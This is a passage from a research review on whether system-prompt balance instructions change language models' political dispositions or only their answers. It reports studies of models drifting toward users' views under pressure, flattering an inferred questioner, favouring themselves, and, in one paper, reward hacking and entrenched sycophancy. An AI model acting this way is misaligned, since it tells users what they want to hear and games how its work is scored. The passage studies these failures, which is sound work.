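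Revealing a user's belief also made GPT-4.1 less accurate at judging which opinions were more popular. The researchers gave it pairs of opinions about personal conduct and asked which had received more votes on Reddit. It was right 77.4 per cent of the time when the prompt was neutral and 71.2 per cent when the prompt contained a user's belief. If a response to that user lists views and states how common each one is, those estimates could also be misleading.

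An LLM judge decided whether each opinion in a discussion also appeared in the model's list. In a test on 100 pairs, it agreed with human raters 80 per cent of the time, and most of its errors counted related but different opinions as matches. This probably inflates coverage both with and without the user's belief, so it's unlikely to explain the drop. The choice of Reddit is a bigger limitation, because its users are disproportionately male and the researchers compared the lists only with what those users wrote.

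A request for ten opinions also differs from an instruction to be balanced, since it sets the number of opinions but not which sides they should represent. More specific instructions may hold up better. In PARETO, charged questions lowered approval of default answers more than approval of balanced answers, which gave each side a paragraph.

### Longer conversations

A model reads its system prompt with every request, so an instruction to give balanced answers stays in view throughout a conversation. But the user's messages accumulate. If a user argues for abolishing the death penalty, after 20 messages the model is reading several pages of that argument along with a single paragraph about balance.

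Vetto, which publishes evaluations of AI models, tested whether models stay neutral when a user keeps pushing. Its 54 scenarios featured users from across the social and economic spectrum, and a panel of four models judged the results. The most common failure was drifting towards the user's view under sustained rhetorical pressure. The tested models had the most trouble keeping a stable position and refusing to endorse the user's.

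Three of the models in the Post's test did very differently here.

| Model | Both sides or right only, Post test | Passed on one attempt, Vetto |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 60% | 72% |

Gemini was the most balanced model in single short answers. Under pressure, it was the worst of the five models Vetto lists, and Grok was the best. The tests used different questions and criteria, so percentages in the same table row aren't comparable. But the change in ranking suggests that a model that readily gives both sides in its first answer may not keep doing so. Results also varied from run to run, so a model that passes once may well fail the next time. Claude's pass rate rose from 57 to 75 per cent when Vetto allowed three attempts.

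Longer conversations don't always make a model more compliant. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) compared how often models gave in to users in single-turn and multi-turn conversations about images. When the user expressed conviction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave in 14.4 per cent of the time in single turns and 42.1 per cent in longer exchanges, while Gemini 3 Flash gave in about as often in both. When the user appealed to authority, Claude's rate fell from 52.3 per cent in single turns to 42.8 per cent in longer exchanges. These questions had correct answers, which disputes about values lack, so the results may not carry over to politics.

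Neither study shows how long the effect of a balance instruction lasts. Measuring that would require running the same conversation with and without the instruction. The user would argue for one side throughout and ask for an overview of the debate after 1, 10 and 20 turns. If the overviews covered more views with the instruction at first, but the same number with or without it by turn 20, the instruction's effect would have faded. A further run could repeat the instruction just before each overview to test whether a reminder restores the missing views.

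## Does an instruction change a model's dispositions or only its answers?

If θ stands for a model's weights (another name for its parameters), s for the system prompt and x for the user's message, the probability of a reply y is

p_θ(y | s, x)

A balance instruction changes s but leaves the trained parameters θ unchanged. If the operator deletes the instruction, the probabilities go back to exactly what they were before, except that a two-sided answer the model has already written may influence the next one if it stays in the conversation.

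Other text can also outweigh an instruction. Post-training teaches models to give the system prompt some priority, but no fixed rule guarantees its influence.

A disposition is a tendency to favour certain content or framing across many prompts, including those without the instruction. A system prompt affects only the responses generated while it is in place, so it cannot change a disposition in this sense. It is unclear how far its effect reaches within those responses. Suppose an instruction to give balanced answers adds a paragraph in favour of the death penalty to an answer that previously supported only abolition. That paragraph may be the only change, or the model may also stop favouring abolition in less visible ways, such as its choice of words.

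### Tests for a changed disposition

The table lists five tests, using a model that favours abolition by default. Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes text.

| Test | Procedure | Result if only the answer changed | Result if the change goes further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Ask the question again without the instruction | The one-sided answer returns | The balanced answer stays |
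| Matched requests | Ask for a speech for abolition and a speech against it | The speech for abolition is still better | The speeches are equally good |
| Forced choice | Make the model pick "abolish" or "keep" | It picks "abolish" as often as before | Its choices change |
| Unrelated task | Have it grade equally good student essays on each side | The essay for abolition gets the higher grade | The grades match |
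| Internal representations | Measure political signals in the activations | The signals stay the same | The signals change too |

A prompt always fails the removal test because it doesn't change the weights, so the test is informative only about training. Testers can run the other four tests with the instruction in place, and a good enough prompt could pass them all.

*More Than Just Style* (2026), a study of personality in language models, separates changes in a model's dispositions from changes in only its answers. It tests an untrained model with and without a prompt, then a trained model with no prompt, with a prompt that supports the training, and with one that opposes it. The opposing prompt shows how much of a trained tendency survives a contrary instruction. The paper also warns that a tendency can become much weaker without reversing, so testers need to measure its size as well as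 its direction.

### Covert bias and Anthropic's prompt

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, by Phan, Kim and colleagues, contains the most direct test of a balance prompt that a company uses. They looked for covert political bias, which they define as unequal treatment of matching topics from the left and the right. For example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity when asked to, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole and criticised particular laws and movements instead. Someone who read only one of these responses would probably not notice a bias.

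Their benchmark has 50 pairs of topics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. Each topic appears in five wordings, including "Argue that…" and "Tell me how…", and with four judgements (good, bad, right and wrong), which makes 1,000 pairs of requests. GPT-5.5 graded the responses on two measures:

- **Sentiment consistency:** The judge reads both responses in a pair and looks for differences in rhetoric and framing, guided by a list of 38 techniques, such as scare quotes or hedging only the inconvenient facts. It grades the pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias.
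- **Helpfulness consistency:** The judge reads each response separately and grades it as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful.

Phan and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 with no system prompt, then with the even-handedness instructions Anthropic publishes for its consumer app. They converted the average grades to percentages, where higher is better.

| Claude Opus 4.7 | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Average of the two |
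|---|---|---|---|
| Without the system prompt | 39.3% | 64.3% | 51.8% |
| With the system prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% | 51.6% |

Phan and colleagues conclude that prompting alone does not remove covert bias. They are clearly right, since a score of 50.8 leaves a good deal of unequal treatment. Anthropic also warns that its prompt is not foolproof. But Phan and colleagues also say the prompt leaves overall consistency essentially unchanged, and that description depends on averaging two quite different things.

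Despite its name, helpfulness consistency does not compare the two responses in a pair. If the three grades count as 0, 50 and 100, a model that helps fully with every speech for abolition and refuses every speech against it scores 50, the same as a model that always gives both sides partial help. The fall from 64.3 to 52.4 therefore means that Claude became less helpful by the judge's standards, not that it began to help the two sides unequally. Of the two measures, only sentiment consistency measures symmetry, and it rose by 11.5 points. With the prompt, Claude scored higher on sentiment consistency than any other company's model did without one (the best of those was Grok 4.1 Fast, at 47.4).

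The drop in helpfulness still matters because a model can treat two sides alike by hedging everything it writes about both. Claude 3 Opus, an older model, scored 48.6 for sentiment but only 24.4 for helpfulness. The prompt moved Opus 4.7 in the same direction, mostly by turning fully helpful responses into partially helpful ones. It is unclear from the scores whether the framing became fairer or the responses just became blander.

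Users also may not miss all of the lost help. Without the prompt, Opus 4.7 scored about 90 for helpfulness when the request began "Argue that" and about 39 when it began "Tell me how". Someone who types "Tell me how bad gun control is" may want a one-sided case, or may have badly phrased a request for information. If the system prompt made Claude add opposing views to its answers, as the November 2026 version does, the judge may have counted some useful additions as failures to help.

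#### How much depends on the judge

Phan and colleagues rescored the models with three other judges, but they report the system-prompt comparison only with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Without the prompt, Opus 4.7's helpfulness score ranged from 45.1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge to 64.3 with GPT-5.5. A judge that reacts unusually strongly to caveats would distort the comparison, and one judge's scores can't rule that out. Consistent leniency would not distort it, because it would raise the scores both with and without the prompt.

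Their own trained model came first under every judge, and its untrained version came last. The order of the models in between varied with the judge, although they write that the ranking holds under every judge. On the average of the two measures, GPT-5.5 ranked first of six commercial models when it judged itself and fourth under each of the other judges. The gaps were small, but Hall's objection to self-grading clearly applies.

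The paper also helps show how even-handed Claude would be without its system prompt, which Anthropic's evaluation left open. On Anthropic's paired-prompt test, Opus 4.7 scored 90 per cent, apparently with no system prompt, while the earlier Claude models scored 94 and 95 per cent with one. The models and judges differ, so the small gap means little, but most of Claude's symmetry on that test probably comes from training.

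### Choices and judgements under an instruction

Forced choices are a harder test of an instruction, because the model can't comply by adding a paragraph or a cautious phrase. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave the Political Compass, a questionnaire of political statements, to Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models. When told to answer as a centrist, the models responded much as they did by default, even though their answers to individual statements placed them on the libertarian left.

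A more detailed instruction doesn't necessarily work better. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a different paper from the one on conformative decoding, compares how models say they rank 16 values with the ranking their choices reveal. The researchers put each model's stated ranking into its system prompt to see whether its choices would follow that ranking. The choices of a few small models matched it slightly better, but those of many models matched it less well, and Claude models consistently got worse. The paper cites an earlier study in which prompts worked much better for a set of three values than for a set of six, so a short instruction to be balanced may work better than a long list of priorities.

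Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, tested a neutrality instruction on a non-political bias, models' preference for themselves. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to evaluate a job candidate who had praised one AI model, security software built on one, and a medical chatbot that ran on one. The models' ratings favoured the option connected with their own identity 65.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no preference. They then repeated six versions of the experiment with an added instruction to be "neutral and unbiased", and the rate fell only to 64.9 per cent.

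In these experiments, the system prompt had a large effect when it told a model which model it was. In a word-association task without this information, GPT-4o paired GPT with good words and Claude with bad ones 51 per cent of the time, close to chance. This rose to 91 per cent when the system prompt identified it as ChatGPT and fell to 0.4 per cent when the prompt identified it as Claude.

"Be neutral" may have failed because it doesn't name the bias to avoid. An instruction such as "do not favour products that use your own model" might have worked better, though Lehr and colleagues did not report testing one. A general request for neutrality can leave a preference almost unchanged even when a different sentence in the same place would reverse it, and the same may happen with political prompts.

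### Training a model to be consistent

Phan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, to treat the two sides alike, using reinforcement learning on about 1,000 prompts. In each round, the model wrote several answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

Half the prompts asked how good or bad something on one side of politics is, and the model earned a reward for giving a direct and substantial answer. The other half were neutral requests such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". For each of these, Gemini had already written one answer with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. The judge placed the new answer on a scale between them and also rated its helpfulness. The reward was the product of two numbers:

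| Answer | Points for balance | Points for helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, at the midpoint | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Helpful, slightly slanted | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Vague, at the midpoint | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Helpful, strongly slanted | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Useless, at the midpoint | 4 | 0 | 0 |

A vague answer therefore earns less than a helpful one with a slight slant, which discourages the model from hedging its way to balance.

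Training raised Qwen's sentiment consistency from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent and its helpfulness consistency from 51.6 to 95.1 per cent. After training, Qwen scored higher on both measures than every commercial model in the comparison.

These gains don't show that training works better than prompting. Phan and colleagues prompted Claude but trained Qwen, which started from much lower scores, and they don't report Qwen's scores with Anthropic's prompt. The training prompts were also very similar to the test prompts, and the judges in training and testing used the same list of 38 techniques, so some of the improvement may be specific to that kind of request.

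#### Transfer to other tasks

Results on different tasks are better evidence of a changed disposition. Phan and colleagues ran three such tests.

The first was Anthropic's paired-prompt test, which uses quite different requests. Qwen's score on it rose from 82 to 98 per cent, but the share of its responses that acknowledged opposing views rose only from 39 to 43 per cent. The training therefore mostly made the model more symmetrical and did little to add viewpoints.

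In the second, the model chose between outcomes that affected different numbers of people from different groups, and the researchers used these choices to estimate how highly it valued each group's lives. Before training, its values for other racial groups typically differed from its value for white people by a factor of about 38. After training, the factor was about 3. For political groups compared with moderates, it fell from about 28 to 5. This is the most striking of the three results because the training prompts contained no requests to trade lives. However, more random choices would also bring the estimated values closer together, and the published averages don't rule that out.

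In the third test, the model chose between pairs of policies for the United States government. The researchers placed the results on an axis derived from simulated politicians, where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. Training moved Qwen from −8.1 to −5.0, the same position as Claude Opus 4.7. The default lean weakened without reversing, a pattern that *More Than Just Style* warns testers not to miss.

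The midpoint this training aims for also depends on how Gemini wrote the two slanted answers. If its right-wing answers were milder than its left-wing ones, the model would learn a midpoint to the left of the true one. In an audit of possible sources, 97.6 per cent of Gemini's pairs were distinct enough to use, compared with 44.6 per cent of GPT-5.5's. Phan and colleagues haven't tested answers written by people.

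#### Can consistency make a fault worse?

A model can also be consistently wrong. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) took open models they had deliberately trained to misbehave and applied seven methods that reward agreement between a model's own outputs. The methods usually reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). But sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, fell in only 25 per cent of 174 runs and generally got worse. Africa and Mani suggest that agreeing with the user is such a stable habit that training for consistency reinforces it.

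This qualifies the gains for Qwen only slightly. The two papers use "consistency" for different things. Africa and Mani's methods mostly learn from the model's own answers, so they can repeat its faults, whereas Phan and colleagues used an outside judge and rewarded equal treatment of opposing topics. Africa and Mani also found almost no average effect on sycophancy in models that had already been post-trained, as Qwen3-14B had.

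Training for political consistency could still plausibly make a model more inclined to agree with users in general, because half of that training rewards it for giving users the case they ask for. An outside judge may not prevent this, since Africa and Mani saw the same rise in sycophancy when a separate reward model chose the training answers. The tests by Phan and colleagues use single requests, so they would not detect a model that gives in to the user over a long conversation.

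### What training does to later instructions

Training can also make a model present several views without being asked. Fu and colleagues compared their trained models, which received no explicit request for several perspectives, with ordinary models tested both with and without such a request. The scores below are the average probability, estimated by a separate program, that a response expresses each perspective on a reference list.

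| Model | No explicit request | Explicit request | Trained, no explicit request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.6 | 27.2 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 17.4 | 21.2 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.0 | 27.3 | 47.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 39.2 | – |

Training passes the removal test here, and it raised coverage far more than the request did. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have internalised the pattern. That seems fair for how the models answer questions of this kind, but it isn't evidence about their forced choices or how they grade essays. The training also taught a fixed layout with a list of perspectives and a summary, so the models may have mostly learned a format.

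The reference lists came from the same dataset as the training examples, and a language model wrote the perspectives before people reviewed them. The advantage of training was smaller on the paper's adjusted version of OvertonBench, which was not used in training. Qwen3-8B scored 0.428 with training and 0.337 with an instruction instead, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.441 with an instruction. A developer who can afford a stronger model may therefore get as much from instructing it as from training a small one.

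Training can also weaken an instruction. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), Harris, Corra and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on political writing that ranged from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. In one version, each training prompt included a label that correctly described the text's slant, while in another the labels were shuffled so that they gave no information about it. They then ran Anthropic's paired-prompt test with a new label, "UNBIASED".

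| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| No slanted training, same unbiased instruction | 82.0% |
| Slanted training with correct labels | 64.8% |
| Slanted training with shuffled labels | 49.4% |
| Slanted training without labels | 49.8% |

None of the slanted training texts was labelled "UNBIASED", so the model trained with correct labels had to generalise from the other labels. Given this label, it recovered almost half of the even-handedness that slanted training had removed. The label helped the model trained with shuffled labels much less, because the labels in its training data were unrelated to slant.

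Harris and colleagues present their method as a way to limit the damage from biased training data, not to improve a model that is already fairly even-handed, and the 82 per cent figure supports that reading. The researchers treat their figures as showing only the direction of the effect, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training texts and the closely related Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the results. The experiment shows that a balance prompt's effect can change when the underlying model changes, so an operator who switches to a new version should test the same wording again.

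### Which behaviour is the underlying one?

There is a good case against assuming, as all of this does, that a model shows its real tendencies without an instruction and that the instruction covers them up. People nearly always use a chatbot with a system prompt, a conversation history and some clue about who is asking. A researcher's bare question is just another context, and an unusual one. If an instruction works in every real conversation, how the model would behave without it makes no practical difference to users.

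The best evidence for this view comes from Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. They gave six models 500 Pew survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. When the prompt contained no information about the user, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77 per cent of the questions. When the researchers added the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", the share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent, a drop of 28 to 62 points depending on the model.

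When the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat instead, the share rose to between 85 and 93 per cent. The conservative sentence moved the answers about eight times as far towards the Republicans' as the progressive sentence moved them towards the Democrats'. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models already answer a bare survey question as if a left-leaning person had asked it. When they asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear, without giving any information about the user, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75 per cent of the time, not far below the 87 per cent for a self-described progressive.

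On this account, a left-leaning score is partly a response to an imagined academic, and no context reveals what the model "really" favours. Two other findings support this account. In identity experiments by Lehr and colleagues, GPT-4o's preference between GPT and Claude depended almost entirely on which model the prompt identified it as. Amayuelas and colleagues found that neutral text varies more with the language of the prompt than with the choice of model.

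#### The case for a default lean

The default lean is still hard to dismiss. Törnberg and Schimmel found it in all six models on three instruments: the Political Compass, a Pew quiz that sorts people into political types, and 1,540 Pew survey questions. It appeared on the Political Compass even though more of the statements are right-leaning than left-leaning, so a tendency to agree should push a model to the right.

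The lean also persisted for most descriptions of the user. Telling the models that the user was an academic researcher moved the Pew results by no more than 5 points. On the 30 most partisan questions, describing the user as a student doing homework, a retiree or an "ordinary American" shifted answers by at most 0.035 on a 0-to-1 distance scale, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. If the models leaned this way only out of politeness to an imagined academic, telling them the user was an ordinary American should have reduced the lean much more. A tendency that holds for a wide range of unremarkable users is a disposition in the ordinary sense, even if one sentence can override it.

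Two other parts of the argument are also open to doubt. Models that leaned further left by default moved further right for the conservative user (r = 0.80), which Törnberg and Schimmel treat as a sign of accommodation. But models that started further left would also have moved further if all of them ended up in roughly the same place, whatever the reason. The correlation is also based on only six models. The models' statements about what the user wanted to hear are uncertain evidence too, because models predicted their own behaviour poorly in Blandfort and Pawar's experiments. Törnberg and Schimmel themselves treat these statements as evidence of how models respond to a prompt, not of what causes the response.

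The sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" may also work partly as an instruction to give a conservative answer, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributes to its effect. They also used multiple-choice questions, which leave no room for presenting two sides. The replication of the Washington Post's test showed that even instructions about length and style affect open answers.

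The two views are compatible if a disposition is a pattern of responses across contexts rather than a single score. A model can lean left by default and still shift easily with context. A developer therefore needs to test a balance prompt with users of different politics as well as with a bare question. If the prompt brings answers to the bare question close to the centre but the conservative sentence still moves them by 50 points, the prompt has changed the model's default but not its tendency to accommodate users.

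### Political signals inside the model

Measuring activations could show whether a change in answers comes with a change inside the model. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) did this for post-training by comparing the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the post-trained model's activations that separates Republican tweets from Democratic ones. A text's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. Tam scored 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be", in both versions of the model.

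The base model continued that sentence with "a right, not a privilege", and it continued a sentence about universal public health insurance by calling the policy a disaster. The post-trained model called abortion access a complex and sensitive topic and began listing arguments on each side. Its scores spanned a range of 0.40, compared with 1.75 for the base model. Five activation features that Tam had linked to partisan content, such as attacks on President Biden, were occasionally active in the base model but never in the post-trained one.

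Tam then added some of these features to the activations while the models were writing. The base model's text became partisan. On a sentence about government diversity programmes, for example, adding the feature for attacks on Biden made it call the programmes "a joke". The post-trained model kept writing balanced descriptions, although its activations had moved by the same amount. Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan information in the model but disconnected it from the output. Tam calls this functional neutrality, as opposed to structural neutrality, which would require the partisan structure itself to be gone.

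"Cut" may be too strong. In earlier work on the same post-trained model, pushing the activations along the whole partisan direction produced partisan text and even reversed its stance, so some of the connection survives. Tam also took the direction from the post-trained model, so the base model's scores may not measure partisanship in the same way. These results also come from only one small model from 2024.

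A system prompt leaves a model's weights unchanged, so if training that changes them leaves partisan information in place, a system prompt certainly does too. This is not necessarily a fault, since a model without any representation of partisanship could hardly write a good speech for each side or notice that an answer gives only one. But the information remains available for one-sided answers, and Tam suggests that clues about a user's politics could build up over a conversation and lead the model to give them.

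Tam's study tests post-training, but the same method would work for a balance prompt. A researcher could give a model the same questions with and without the prompt and compare the partisan scores. The scores alone would not be enough to answer the question, since in Tam's experiment they moved by the same amount in both models while the text changed in only one. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a more direct technique, activation patching, to find the neurons that carry a model's political stance. This technique replaces some of the model's activations with those from another run. A researcher could copy those neurons' activations from a run with the balance prompt into a run without it. If the second answer also became balanced, the prompt would be acting on the model's stance. If it stayed one-sided, the prompt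 would more likely be working through something else, such as the layout of the answer.
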